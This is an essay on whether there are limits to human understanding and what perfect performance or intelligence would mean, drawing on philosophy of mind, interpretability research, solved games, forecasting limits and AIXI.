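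Sliding a cube in a fourth direction, at right angles to all three of its own, produces a tesseract. The cube's starting and final positions each contribute 8 corners, for a total of 16. They also contribute 12 edges each, and each of the cube's 8 corners traces another edge as it moves, for a total of 32. Nobody can point in the fourth direction, and even mathematicians may be unable to picture a tesseract as they picture a cube. But anyone who has followed the reasoning can explain why it has 32 edges, and can work out that the five-dimensional version has 2 × 32 + 16 = 80.

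That is understanding, and it doesn't require a mental picture. Limits on the human imagination alone would not stop us from understanding things.

However, an accurate theory doesn't guarantee understanding. Vlerick and Boudry's distinction leaves out the case in which people make correct predictions with a true theory but can't see why it is true. To answer McGinn's claim that we will never have the true theory, they only have to show that having a theory is different from finding it intuitive. To answer Rees, who says that computing something is not the same as comprehending it, they would have to show that people could also understand the theory.

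Quantum mechanics makes extremely accurate predictions, but it is hard to say how well physicists understand it. Suppose a particle can reach a detector by either of two routes. Contrary to common sense, opening the second route can make the particle less likely to arrive. Each route has a number called an amplitude, which can be negative. Physicists add the amplitudes of the open routes and square the result to get the probability of arrival. If the amplitudes are 1/2 and −1/2, the particle will arrive a quarter of the time when either route is open alone. When both are open, the amplitudes add up to 0 and the particle never arrives.

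The physicist Richard Feynman said that nobody understands quantum mechanics. But a physicist who knows about amplitudes can explain why opening the second route stops the particle, and can predict the results of experiments no one has done. Boudry and colleagues write that experts often sense an answer is wrong before doing the detailed calculation. They also note that physicists can describe a quantum state in several mathematical ways that give the same predictions, and don't try to agree on which is the true picture. So physicists understand a lot about how quantum effects depend on each other, but much less about what the theory says the world is like.

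Intuition can improve as well. People once found it absurd that the Earth moves or that invisible organisms can kill us. Boudry and colleagues think metaphors help, partly because each new idea can become the basis for another. Isaac Newton imagined a cannonball fired from a very high mountain to explain how a planet stays in orbit. Once people were used to the idea of orbits, Ernest Rutherford could compare the atom to the solar system. The comparison is inaccurate, and physics students must later give it up, but it prepares them for a better theory.

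### Bare brains and scaffolded minds

Many arguments for closure are about what one person can do unaided. Boudry and colleagues think this is the wrong place to look for the limits of science. We can't see ultraviolet light, X-rays or radio waves, but instruments convert them into images and readings we can see. Writing stores more than anyone can remember, and computers run climate models that no one could work out in their head. The scientific community understands every detail of how physicists discovered the Higgs boson, though probably no single scientist does.

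McGinn has compared thinking to moving. We walk well and swim with some effort, and he said that we shouldn't even attempt to fly. Vlerick replies that people do fly, in aeroplanes. In his view, we shouldn't judge what people can think by what they can do without mathematics, instruments or each other.

The comparison with flying also helps McGinn's case, because an aeroplane carries its passengers with it, whereas a machine can reach an answer that people don't understand. Similarly, a group whose members each understand one part of a theory may make excellent predictions without anyone seeing why the theory is true.

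McGinn could also say that understanding consciousness requires a new kind of concept, which extra processing power wouldn't provide. Vlerick answers that aids can change how people think as well as how much they can process. The philosopher Immanuel Kant argued that people can only think of space and time as independent and absolute. Einstein found another way to think of them, with the help of mathematics and the work of earlier scientists. Anyone in Kant's day who declared relativity unthinkable would have been wrong, because the older view was a habit of thought rather than a fixed limit.

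Einstein shows that at least one apparent limit was not real, but others may be. Instruments let us detect ultraviolet light by converting it into something our eyes can see. Similarly, an aid to thought can help a person understand something only by turning it into ideas the person can grasp or learn to grasp. Nobody knows whether this is possible for every truth.

### A wall or a swamp?

Boudry and colleagues think science is more likely to get stuck in a swamp, where each step takes more effort but no particular step is impossible, than to hit the wall that writers on the limits of the mind often imply. Planck similarly wrote that every advance in science makes the next task harder, so researchers have to divide the work among more people.

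We can't tell from diminishing returns whether human understanding has a bound. Suppose that people gain one unit of understanding in the first year, 1/2 in the second, 1/3 in the third, and so on. Their total passes 2 in year 4 but doesn't pass 10 until year 12,367. It eventually passes every number, though, so it has no bound. If the yearly gains are instead 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, and so on, the total never reaches 2. In both cases people learn something every year, but less than the year before. The two cases might feel the same to them, although only the second has a level they will never reach.

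There could also be a fixed limit on our understanding of consciousness and none on our understanding of physics. Whether progress stops abruptly or gradually slows would affect how scientists experience the end of science, but the difference doesn't show that we can understand everything.

### Who has to prove what?

Boudry and colleagues put the burden of proof on the pessimists. For every supposed mystery, they say, pessimists should show that no possible combination of aids, including ones nobody has invented yet, would bring us any closer to a solution.

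Mathematicians can sometimes prove that a set of tools has fixed limits. Greek geometers looked for a way to divide any angle into three equal parts with a compass and an unmarked ruler. In 1837 the French mathematician Pierre Wantzel proved that there isn't one. Starting from a length of 1, these tools can only produce lengths that you can get from whole numbers by adding, subtracting, multiplying, dividing and taking square roots. Dividing a 60° angle into three equal parts would give a length x for which 8x³ − 6x − 1 = 0, and those operations can't produce that x. The proof covers every way of using the two tools, however many steps it takes. It doesn't cover other tools, and Archimedes had shown long before that the division is possible if the ruler has two marks on it.

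Wantzel could prove this because he knew exactly what a compass and ruler can do. No one has an equally exact account of how people form concepts, let alone of every aid they might invent. Pessimists therefore can't meet the demand at present, and McGinn isn't justified in being certain that people will never explain consciousness.

But optimists who claim we can understand everything have a similar problem. They would have to show that for every truth, some combination of aids would let people understand it. The history of science gives them some support, since people have come to understand many things that once seemed incomprehensible. But we would have the same record of successes even if there were other truths we could never understand.

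Each side therefore has to prove its own claim. Rees only doubts that we can understand everything, so he needs much less evidence than McGinn. A draft of *The end of inquiry?* (Boudry and Vlerick, 2018) concluded that there is no good reason to suspect that human comprehension has an outer limit. The published version, which is more careful, calls pessimism premature but admits that people may never fully represent some parts of reality or fully comprehend some theories.

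No one has shown that humans are incapable of understanding consciousness, or any other particular subject, even with every aid they could use. But the criticism leaves open the weaker possibility that there are truths people could state and use for prediction without ever understanding why they hold, and others they could never even ask about. In *Cognitive Closure De Dicto and De Re*, McGinn accepts that nobody can give an example of something completely inaccessible to human thought, but denies that this makes the idea incoherent.

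### Would machines have fixed limits too?

Pinker's argument doesn't apply directly to machines, because they aren't products of natural selection. Fodor's does, since it covers any mind with a built-in structure. If Fodor is right, a machine could understand things that we can't but would have limits of its own.

Mathematicians can prove a narrow version of Fodor's conclusion. A mind that has to think in finite strings of symbols from a fixed alphabet can't describe every number, because there are more numbers with endless decimals than there are strings. Another mind could have a special symbol for one of the numbers the first mind can't describe, but it would still be unable to describe most of the others. The same limit applies to people and machines. It isn't much of a limit on understanding, though, because a number like this has no pattern that a short rule could capture, so there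 may be nothing about it to explain.

Even if every mind has limits, each truth may be understandable to some mind. Suppose there are only three minds and three truths, and each mind is unable to understand a different one. No mind understands all three truths, but two minds understand each truth. McGinn calls a problem relatively closed if some kinds of mind can solve it and others can't, as people can solve arithmetic problems that an armadillo can't. He calls it absolutely closed if no possible mind could solve it, and only this kind of closure would limit what can be understood at all.

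Universal computers can differ greatly in structure and still have the same limits on what they can compute. Deutsch believes minds are like this, in which case humans and machines share whatever limits there are. Boudry and colleagues suggest that other animals may be like adding machines, with fixed limits, while people are more like universal computers. But the universality of computers doesn't show that people can form every concept they might need.

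McGinn writes that our descendants could have much larger frontal lobes and still fail to solve the mind–body problem if they still formed their concepts through perception and introspection. His argument implies the same for a machine that learned about the world in those ways, however fast it was and however much memory it had. He can just about imagine a mind that thinks about brains and consciousness without relying on perception or introspection, in the way we seem to think about numbers. But he would not be surprised if no possible mind could solve the problem.

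## Whether a concept no human could grasp makes sense

As McGinn accepts, nobody can give an example of a concept that no human could grasp, because anyone who could explain it would have grasped it. If no example is possible, it is hard to see what it means to say that such concepts exist, or what could count as evidence that they do.

A claim that something exists can be meaningful and true even if nobody can give an example. People will only ever write down finitely many whole numbers in digits, so there are some that nobody will ever write down. We understand this claim and know it is true, even though nobody can write down one of those numbers as an example. But we know what all whole numbers are like, whereas we could describe a concept beyond human reach only in very general words, such as "concept" and "true". Some philosophers doubt that those words still mean anything when used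 this broadly.

### A language nobody could translate

The philosopher Donald Davidson gave the best-known argument for this doubt in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1973). He argued against the idea that people might have different conceptual schemes, systems of concepts so unlike each other that one group's beliefs have no counterpart in the other's. He assumed that people who can translate each other's languages share a scheme. People with a completely different scheme would therefore speak a language that we couldn't translate at all.

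Suppose explorers on another planet find creatures that make complicated noises, and after years of study nobody can interpret any of them. Waterfalls make complicated noises too, so complexity isn't enough reason to call these noises a language. Davidson points out that speakers need very specific beliefs and intentions. For example, someone who asserts that perseverance keeps honour bright must intend to present himself as believing exactly that. It is hard to attribute such a belief to a creature if we can't translate a word it says. Davidson admits that this alone doesn't prove his case.

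His main argument is about truth. People who believe in alien schemes often say that a scheme organises the world or fits the evidence. Davidson replies that you can't organise a wardrobe without arranging the things in it, and that we could partly translate a language that sorted shoes and shirts. He thinks fitting all the possible evidence is just another way of being true. An alien scheme would then be a set of largely true sentences that we can't translate.

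Davidson denies that we understand "true" well enough to make sense of this. He relies on the logician Alfred Tarski's test for theories of truth. A theory of truth for German, written in English, must imply that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. It must imply a statement of this form for every German sentence, with the sentence's English translation as the second half. Davidson concludes that we have no concept of truth that is independent of translation.

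Tarski's test doesn't support such a strong conclusion. If we couldn't translate a language, we couldn't say in English what would make each of its sentences true, but they might still be true. Someone who finds a diary in an unknown cipher can reasonably believe most of it is true before reading a word. Davidson could answer that someone might one day decipher the diary, but then he needs a separate reason to think people could decipher everything.

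Davidson also imagines that we can translate Saturnian into English and Saturnians can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. He asks how we would know that a Saturnian was translating Plutonian. If she told us so, we might wonder whether we had misunderstood her.

There could be good evidence that we hadn't misunderstood the Saturnians. Suppose we had talked with them successfully for years, and then one of them listened to a Plutonian and built a machine no Saturnian had been able to build before. It would be more reasonable to accept her explanation than to decide that we had been misunderstanding Saturnian. Davidson's own account of interpretation supports this, because he says we can only understand other people by assuming they are right about most things.

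### A few missing concepts

Rees and McGinn's view doesn't depend on a wholly untranslatable language making sense. A superior mind could share most of our concepts and have a few that we could never acquire. Davidson accepts that one language may have terms with no equivalent in another. He says we can make sense of such gaps when they are local and we can translate most of the language around them.

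Davidson does argue that it is hard to say exactly which concepts another mind has that we lack. Suppose a ketch sails past and your friend calls it a yawl, a similar boat with its smaller mast further back. He may have misjudged where the mast is, or he may use "yawl" for the boats you call ketches. You choose whichever interpretation gives him more sensible beliefs. Davidson thinks no evidence can force us to attribute a disagreement to different concepts rather than different beliefs. But this difficulty doesn't show that we could learn every concept another mind has.

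Davidson's argument doesn't help Deutsch much either. Davidson says that if we can't make sense of conceptual schemes being different, we can't say that everyone shares the same one. *In defence of a Dogma* (2004) argues that Davidson equivocates when he moves from the claim that there are no untranslatable languages to the conclusion that there are no alternative schemes.

Translating a truth is also different from understanding it. Edward (2009), in *Nagel on Conceivability*, imagines a child who knows the rules of chess and sees a player resign. The players explain that the opponent could have forced checkmate in four moves, and show how on the board. The child can't follow, and tests show that they never will, except in simple positions. Yet the explanation uses only concepts the child has, such as "king" and "move". Similarly, every truth a superior mind knows could have an English translation,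 and some translations might be too complicated for any human to follow. Edward points out that Davidson could accept this.

### Nagel's nine-year-olds

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), the philosopher Thomas Nagel interpreted Davidson's position as implying that people like us could conceive of anything that exists. Edward explains that "people like us" means people whose mental abilities are not dramatically better or worse than Nagel's. "Could" includes what they could learn to conceive of. For example, someone who has never seen snow may be unable to think about it falling, but can learn to.

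Nagel asks us to imagine people who have a mental age of nine all their lives. We understand truths that they never will. If one of them claimed that they could conceive of everything, the claim would be false. There might also be people as far above us as we are above this group, so we could be making the same mistake if we claimed this about ourselves.

A review of Nagel's book in The New York Review of Books compares us instead with a dog that can't understand calculus. Nagel's nine-year-olds are a better comparison because they have language, which Dennett and Kriegel think sets us apart from animals with limited minds. The nine-year-olds can ask questions and form endlessly many sentences, but there are still things they will never understand.

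Edward replies that Nagel explains only why it is natural to believe in truths beyond us. Similarly, someone could explain why it is natural to believe in free will without refuting determinism, the view that earlier events fix everything we do. Nagel would also have to answer Davidson's reasons, and he never discusses the appeal to Tarski.

Nagel's example refutes one argument, however. Suppose a nine-year-old says, "We can't give an example of a concept we could never grasp, so there are no such concepts." The premise is as true of the nine-year-olds as of us, but their conclusion is false. The argument is therefore invalid, and we can't rely on it either. We would need another premise that is true of us and false of them. Deutsch's claim that people are universal explainers would be such a premise, but it needs its own defence.

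The example gives us little reason to think that we are limited too. If you learn that your neighbour's locked safe contains money, you know that a locked safe can contain something, but you still don't know whether yours does.

### Wolpert's questions

In his essay, Wolpert poses twelve questions that lead up to asking what we could ever know about things we can't conceive of. He distinguishes these from things we can conceive of but can never find out, such as how many cells a particular dinosaur had 90 million years ago.

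Wolpert's main example is the paramecium, a single-celled organism. It can't answer questions about physics, and it doesn't even have the idea of a question. He asks whether understanding reality might require something as basic as questions and answers, but which we can't imagine any more than a paramecium can imagine a question. If so, our ability to ask questions might help us understand reality no more than a paramecium's ability to follow chemicals in the water does.

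Wolpert offers a statistical reason to expect that we have such limits. No other species can understand our science, so each lacks some of the abilities needed to understand reality. He suggests applying Laplace's law of succession. Under this rule, if all n cases so far have gone the same way, the probability that the next one will too is (n + 1)/(n + 2). With a billion limited species, the chance that humans are not limited would be about one in a billion.

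Wolpert calls this argument crude, but a worse problem is that the same calculation would make it almost certain that humans can't read, since no other species can. The rule is only suitable when we know nothing that sets the next case apart from the others.

Wolpert also thinks mathematics may be narrower than it looks. Every mathematical statement is a finite string of symbols from a finite set ("1 + 1 = 2" has five), and every proof is a finite string of statements. Human language has the same form, and Wolpert thinks we would be very lucky if a tool developed for chatting round a campfire could capture all of reality. He imagines an ant that can describe the world only in scent trails and thinks itself lucky to have exactly what it needs to do so.

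Comparing language to scent trails isn't quite fair, because language can describe scent trails, which can't describe language. Finite strings can also encode pictures, music and computer programs, and a finite proof can cover infinitely many cases, as the proof about sums of two squares does. Wolpert accepts that mathematicians have studied infinitely long sentences and other infinite structures, but he replies that they do so in finite sentences, which only refer to structures that nobody can hold in mind. Referring to a structure may still be enough to understand it, since people understand a great deal about whole numbers without having all of them in mind at once.

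His essay is itself a finite string of English words, so by his own argument it may leave out something that would prove him wrong. He answers that mathematicians don't give up a theorem just because they can't prove that their axioms are consistent, and that a mere possibility is no reason to reject an argument. This is a good answer, but by the same standard, the mere possibility that there are things we can't conceive of is no reason to accept his conclusion that there are.

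Wolpert concludes that our present reasoning can't settle the matter. We can never rule out that something we can't conceive of affects what we observe, but our limits would also prevent us from confirming it. He suggests several ways to get further, including building computers more powerful than any Turing machine, extending our brains and talking to whales or extraterrestrials. Finally, he suggests waiting for our successors, whether genetically engineered people or AI systems, and asking them. He expects them to arrive within 50 to 100 years.

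We could learn from a machine that such concepts exist even if we couldn't understand them, just as a nine-year-old can learn from an adult that there is a subject called calculus. If the machine had been right about everything we could check, we would have some reason to believe it when it said that we could never grasp a certain concept. But to know this, the machine would need more than a long record of failing to teach us. It might need something like a proof of the human mind's limits, similar to Wantzel's proof about the limits of the compass and ruler. People might be able to follow that proof and understand why they could never grasp the concept.

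### Alien concepts

Researchers already have machines whose methods they don't fully understand. A neural network that plays Go or predicts the shape of a protein develops its method during training, rather than following one that someone wrote out. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its response to each input. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to find out how a network works by studying what happens inside it.

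Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ask whether an attempt to explain a neural network could fail because of the concepts the network uses. People already have some of these concepts and could learn others from a good explanation. But the network may also rely on "alien concepts", which nobody could put into terms that humans understand.

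Interpretability research can only succeed if alien concepts are rare or unimportant. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore propose the conjecture of explanatory optimism. Its strong form is that people could understand everything important to the behaviour of a certain class of intelligent systems, given enough time, good explanations and aids such as external memory. The weak form is that they could understand most of it. Under either form, people may first have to learn the machine's concepts.

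The principle resembles Deutsch's view, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi present it as a conjecture and don't argue for it. Interpretability researchers need at least the weak form to be true, but that is no evidence that it is. The conjecture is also hard to test because it covers only intelligences "within some explanatory complexity class", and no one has defined these classes. If people failed to understand a machine, a defender could always say that the machine belonged to a higher class.

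Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that an explanation's length should grow more slowly than the number of parameters, n. That still allows very long explanations. For a network with a trillion parameters, the square root of n is a million, but n/log₂ n, which also grows more slowly than n, is about 25 billion.

According to one hypothesis, networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they get larger and predict better. If people's concepts fit the same pattern, alien concepts may become less of a problem as networks improve. But large networks could also converge on concepts that no human has.

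Researchers can examine a network much more closely than they could a Plutonian, because they can read and change every number inside it. This might seem to let them recognise an alien concept without translating it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt Jacqueline Harding's three tests for whether a pattern of activity represents a property, such as the presence of a wheel in a picture. The pattern must carry information about the property, the network must use that information, and researchers must be able to make the network misrepresent the property by changing the pattern.

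To apply these tests, researchers have to say which property they are testing for, and they couldn't do that for an alien concept. They might find that the network does worse without a certain pattern, which would show that the pattern matters but not what it represents. This is a milder form of Davidson's problem, because the pattern could represent one alien concept or a mixture of familiar ones.

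### What could count as evidence

We can have strong evidence of a difference that we can't detect ourselves. Suppose a colour-blind man has a red ball and a green ball that look the same to him. He puts them behind his back, swaps them or leaves them as they were, and then shows them to his wife and asks whether he swapped them. If she were guessing, her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers he can be almost certain that the balls differ, though he hasn't learned from the test what the difference is.

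In computer science, a zero-knowledge proof is a procedure that convinces someone of a claim without revealing anything else. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare such proofs to an oracle's predictions, which may give us good reason to believe something but don't help us understand it.

A machine could give us evidence of this kind. Suppose a neural network sorts newly invented materials into two groups, and experiments show that everything in the first group conducts electricity without resistance and nothing in the second does. Nobody can work out how the network tells them apart. Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply the "no miracles" argument from philosophy to such cases. It would be a miracle if a completely wrong scientific theory kept making accurate new predictions. Likewise, a network that predicts new cases so well has probably found a real pattern, and it can't just have memorised a list.

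But that doesn't mean humans can't understand the pattern. People may not have found the explanation yet. The machine might be combining thousands of small, familiar rules, with no single idea behind them. Or the explanation might use familiar concepts but have too many parts for anyone to follow, like the one Edward's child can't follow. Human understanding would then have a limit, even though people could grasp each concept involved.

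A long failure to explain the machine is stronger evidence of an ungraspable concept if people were likely to succeed when they were capable of it. Suppose we start with a 10% chance that the machine relies on an ungraspable concept, and that researchers would still have a 30% chance of failing if it doesn't. After they fail, the first probability rises to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3), or about 27%. If their methods were good enough to fail only 5% of the time, it would rise to about 69%. Interpretability is a young field, so its failures so far are weak evidence.

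Some results would be stronger evidence. If someone reproduced the machine's success with a very short program that nobody understood, the success would be less likely to depend on a tangle of thousands of rules. A short program can still be hard to understand, just as a compressed file is usually no clearer than the original. Another such result would be if one machine sent another a short message that enabled it to solve new problems, and people who studied the same message for years couldn't solve them. This would be like the case of the Saturnian and the Plutonian, and we would have good evidence that the message contained something we had missed.

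If people could learn concepts that had baffled them when a machine first used them, that would be evidence for optimism, and researchers have begun to test whether they can. Each success proves that humans can grasp that concept, but no number of failures proves that they can't grasp another. Even a growing list of unexplained machine successes might only mean that machines were producing them faster than people could study them. It would be stronger evidence of a limit if a few successes with short programs stayed unexplained after decades of work, while people explained newer ones that had looked harder.

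## Perfection: what the best possible performance would be

People have already reached perfection at noughts and crosses. An adult who knows how to play never loses, and no machine could do better against an opponent who makes no mistakes. When people ask whether AI could become perfect, they usually mean something much broader, such as a mind that nothing could improve.

The best possible performance is the highest result that any agent could reach on a given task with given information and resources. It can change if the task, the information or the resources change.

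### Solved games

Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions. In *Checkers Is Solved*, Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. Their program can play either side without ever losing, whereas Marion Tinsley, whom they call the greatest player who ever lived, lost only three games between 1950 and 1991.

Researchers distinguish three levels of solving a game:

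| Level | What people know | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ultra-weak | The result of perfect play from the start, but not how to achieve it | Hex on large boards, which the first player can win |
| Weak | The result, and a strategy that guarantees it from the start | Checkers |
| Strong | The result of perfect play from every position | Awari, an African board game |

*Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) gives a weak solution of Othello, which has roughly 10²⁸ possible positions, and shows that perfect play by both sides also ends in a draw. Takizawa had to solve about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares, and his computers examined about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ positions in the process.

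Takizawa's program never loses, but he doesn't guarantee that it will take advantage of an opponent's blunder. Likewise, the checkers proof may not show how to win after an opponent makes a losing mistake. Both programs are perfect if the task is never to lose, but nobody has shown that either gets the best possible result from every position.

Even a strong solution may not produce the best result against a particular opponent. Suppose two moves lead to a draw with perfect play, but your opponent makes a losing mistake half the time after the first and never after the second. The solution lists both as draws, but a player who knows the opponent will choose the first and win more games. The best possible result therefore depends on knowledge of the opponent as well as the position.

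### Working backwards from the end

A simpler game shows how to solve a game backwards. Two players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. If it's your turn with one, two or three left, you can take them all and win. With four left, you lose, because whatever you take leaves your opponent with one, two or three. With five, six or seven, you can leave four and win, but with eight you lose again.

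You could go on like this and make a table for a pile of any size. But you would soon notice that the losing numbers are the multiples of four, and you could work out why. Whatever your opponent takes, you can take enough to make four between you. Once you understand this, you no longer need the table to see that with 21 counters you should take one and leave 20.

Computers solve chess endgames in the same way. A program lists every position with a given set of pieces and marks those in which Black is checkmated. Next it marks the positions from which White can checkmate in one move, then those in which every Black move leads to one of these positions. It continues until it can't mark any more, then does the same for Black's wins. The remaining positions are draws.

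In chess, a king and queen against a king can be arranged in about 40,000 ways, and each extra piece multiplies that number by about 60. Programmers have completed tables for all endings with up to seven pieces, counting the kings. These tables cover about 424 trillion positions.

Schaeffer and colleagues worked backwards to solve all 39 trillion checkers positions with ten or fewer pieces. They also searched forwards from the start until every line they needed reached a solved position. The forward search could skip most lines, because to prove that you can draw, you need only one good reply to each of your opponent's moves. With eight choices at each turn, there are about a billion ways to play the next ten moves, five by each side, but the proof may need as few as 8⁵, or 32,768, of them.

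The longest forced wins in the chess tables are far longer than anyone had expected. In one position, one side can force checkmate, but it takes 549 moves if the defender resists as long as possible. Under tournament rules, a player can claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, which turns some of the wins in the tables into draws. Perfect play from the same position can therefore give a different result when the task changes.

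The best move can also depend on the player's exact goal. In one ending, White can capture a rook immediately and give checkmate on the third move, or ignore the rook and give checkmate on the second. Taking the rook is the best move in a table that counts the moves until the next winning capture, but not in one that counts the moves until checkmate.

### Perfect moves without reasons

In ChessBase's *Frederic's chess tales*, Frederic Friedel calls the play in these endings "completely incomprehensible". He describes visiting Garry Kasparov and four leading analysts as they prepared for a world championship match. Friedel told them about six-piece endings in which the attacker must find more than 200 accurate moves, and proposed an experiment. Kasparov replied that they already knew humans couldn't solve such endings.

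Strong players can fail at easier endings too, at least at first. According to ChessBase's *How God plays chess*, several masters tried and failed to win with a queen against a rook while a computer defended perfectly, and they laughed in amazement at its defence. Peter Leko, a talented 14-year-old staying with the author, also failed. The next morning he said he had worked out a strategy while lying in bed in the dark, and he then beat the computer with flawless play.

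Published analysis can also help players. *A Database as a Second* describes how the grandmaster Jan Timman used computer studies of two bishops against a knight to prepare for the rest of a game at Linares in 1992, and he won the game. But it says that perfect endgame tables had left grandmaster play largely unchanged.

These are only anecdotes, but they fit what the tables contain, which is a result and a number of moves for each position, with no reasons. Leko found a strategy he could remember, much as a player can find the rule about multiples of four. Nobody has found anything similar for the mate in 549.

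A short program can produce that mate, but there may be no short explanation of it. Understanding how a program works doesn't always mean understanding its results. This program needs only the rules of chess and the method of working backwards, and people fully understand both. They can also check that each move leads to a position one step closer to checkmate. But they still can't say what makes one move good and a similar one bad, or predict what the table will give for a new position.

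### The best possible forecast

Chess and checkers have no luck and no information hidden from the players, but in forecasting even the best possible performance can include mistakes.

Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time, each toss is independent, and forecasters know nothing else about it. Someone who always predicts heads will be right 70% of the time on average. Someone who predicts heads on a fraction q of the tosses will be right with probability 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q, which is highest when q = 1. If they predict heads 70% of the time to match the coin, they will be right only 58% of the time. A lucky forecaster might get ten tosses in a row right, but no method can average more than 70%.

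Forecasters often give probabilities instead of a plain yes or no. A common way to grade them is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0. Lower scores are better. If someone always forecasts a probability f of heads, their expected score is:

0.7(1 − f)² + 0.3f² = 0.21 + (f − 0.7)²

If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, the best forecast is a 0.7 probability of heads, which gives an expected squared error of 0.21. A forecast of 0.5 gives 0.25, and complete confidence in heads gives 0.3. The 0.21 is irreducible error, meaning that no predictor with the same information, even a superintelligence, could do better on average than by always forecasting 0.7.

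More information can lower the limit. Suppose that before each toss, someone picks one of two coins at random. The first lands heads 95% of the time and the second 45%, so heads still comes up 70% of the time overall. A forecaster who can see which coin it is should predict heads for the first and tails for the second. With a high-speed camera and a fast computer, a forecaster might be able to calculate how the coin will land.

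| What the forecaster knows | Best average accuracy | Best expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Heads comes up 70% of the time | 70% | 0.21 |
| Which of the two coins it is | 75% | 0.1475 |
| The coin's exact motion, if that settles how it lands | 100% | 0 |

A forecaster who scores 0.215 is almost perfect if nobody can see which coin it is, but could improve a lot if someone can. So we can't tell whether the forecaster is near the limit without specifying what they know.

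Resources matter as well. If the computer needs two seconds to work out how the coin will land, and the coin lands after one, the camera provides all the information needed for a perfect prediction, but the forecaster doesn't have enough time to use it.

Something can also look random when it isn't. Someone who sees the digits 2, 6, 5, 3, 5 and doesn't recognise them has about one chance in ten of guessing the next, but someone who knows where they come in π can work out that it is 8. So even a long record of failed predictions doesn't prove that the remaining error is irreducible, because a better forecaster might find a pattern that everyone else has missed.

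In some cases, though, more information may never help. Müller (2020), in *Undecidability and unpredictability*, explains that under quantum theory, even complete knowledge of the world's present state isn't always enough to predict what will happen. A physicist can prepare a particle so that a measurement has two equally likely results. If the theory is right, nobody can expect to predict the result correctly more than 50% of the time, however intelligent they are. Some physicists believe hidden facts about the particle determine the result, but on their theory too, nobody could learn enough about those facts to predict it.

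This limits prediction more clearly than it limits understanding. A physicist can explain why the two results are equally likely and still be unable to predict which will happen next.

### A score for general intelligence

A perfect checkers player may be useless at everything else, so defining perfect intelligence requires a way to combine performance at many tasks into one score. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed one in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which defines intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

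They picture an agent that chooses actions and an environment that responds to each one with an observation and a reward. In their Two Coins Game, the agent guesses how many heads two coins will show and receives a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, while none and two each come up a quarter of the time, so the best strategy is always to guess one, which earns 50 cents a round on average. If the coins turn out to be biased, an intelligent agent will notice and change its guess.

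The score is written with the Greek letter upsilon:

Υ(π) = the sum, over every environment μ, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Its parts are:

- π is the agent, which can be any way of choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment. Legg and Hutter include every environment whose behaviour a computer program can describe, as long as the total reward can never exceed 1. Chance can play a part, provided that a program can calculate the probabilities.
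- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the length, in binary digits or bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. The program has to run on a particular universal computer, called the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and each extra bit halves the weight.

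IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would get a very low score because it could only play chess. A simple program that remembered which actions had earned rewards would do better, since that helps a little in many environments.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same positive weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, many rules fit a sequence that starts 2, 4, 6, but intelligence tests reward the simplest one.

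*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to link intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The argument does have a gap, because Occam's razor is advice about what to believe when several explanations fit, and it does not by itself imply that doing well in simple environments should count for more.

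### The perfect agent that nobody can build

Hutter had already described an agent, AIXI, that gets the highest possible score. It gives every computable environment μ the weight 2^(−K(μ)) as its starting probability. After each observation, it raises the probability of environments that made the observation likely and lowers that of the others. Before each action, it considers everything that could happen next in every environment and chooses the action with the highest expected reward.

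AIXI scores highest because Legg and Hutter define the score as a weighted average of rewards over all environments, and AIXI is the agent that maximises that same average.

A perfect agent won't get the best result in every environment. Legg and Hutter imagine someone who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks about each in turn, "Yes or No?" You receive the note if you say yes and lose it if you say no. After twelve rounds, any intelligent person would keep saying yes. But unknown to you, the questioner will shoot anyone who says yes in round 13. A less intelligent person who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Saying yes is still the best choice given what you know, so a perfect agent would say yes too.

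No computer could run AIXI, because no program can calculate K for every environment. Suppose you have found a 50-bit program that describes an environment. To show that it is the shortest, you have to rule out every shorter program. You can run them all, but some may still be running after a year, and one of those might produce the right description tomorrow. No general method can determine which of them will never finish.

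Even if we knew every value of K, the calculation would be far too long. With two possible actions and ten possible responses at each step, there are 20²⁰, or about 10²⁶, ways the next twenty steps could go. Legg and Veness say in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that turning the definition into a practical test isn't straightforward.

In theory, a real program could score close to AIXI. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, use a version of the score in which later rewards count for less. If rewards after the first thousand steps hardly matter, a program with a table of what AIXI would do in those steps would score almost as much as AIXI, and a longer table would bring it even closer. Such tables exist as mathematical objects, but no single method can fill in tables of every length. Programs' scores therefore have an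 upper bound that none of them reaches, so no program has the highest score.

### How the choice of machine changes the ranking

AIXI would still give "perfect intelligence" an exact meaning if everyone had to use the same weights. But the weights depend on the reference machine, because a program that is short in one programming language can be longer in another.

This usually matters very little for the length of descriptions. If one machine can imitate another using a short translation program, the two measures of complexity differ by at most the length of that program. A difference of three bits is trivial for a description a million bits long. But each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so three bits change it by a factor of eight.

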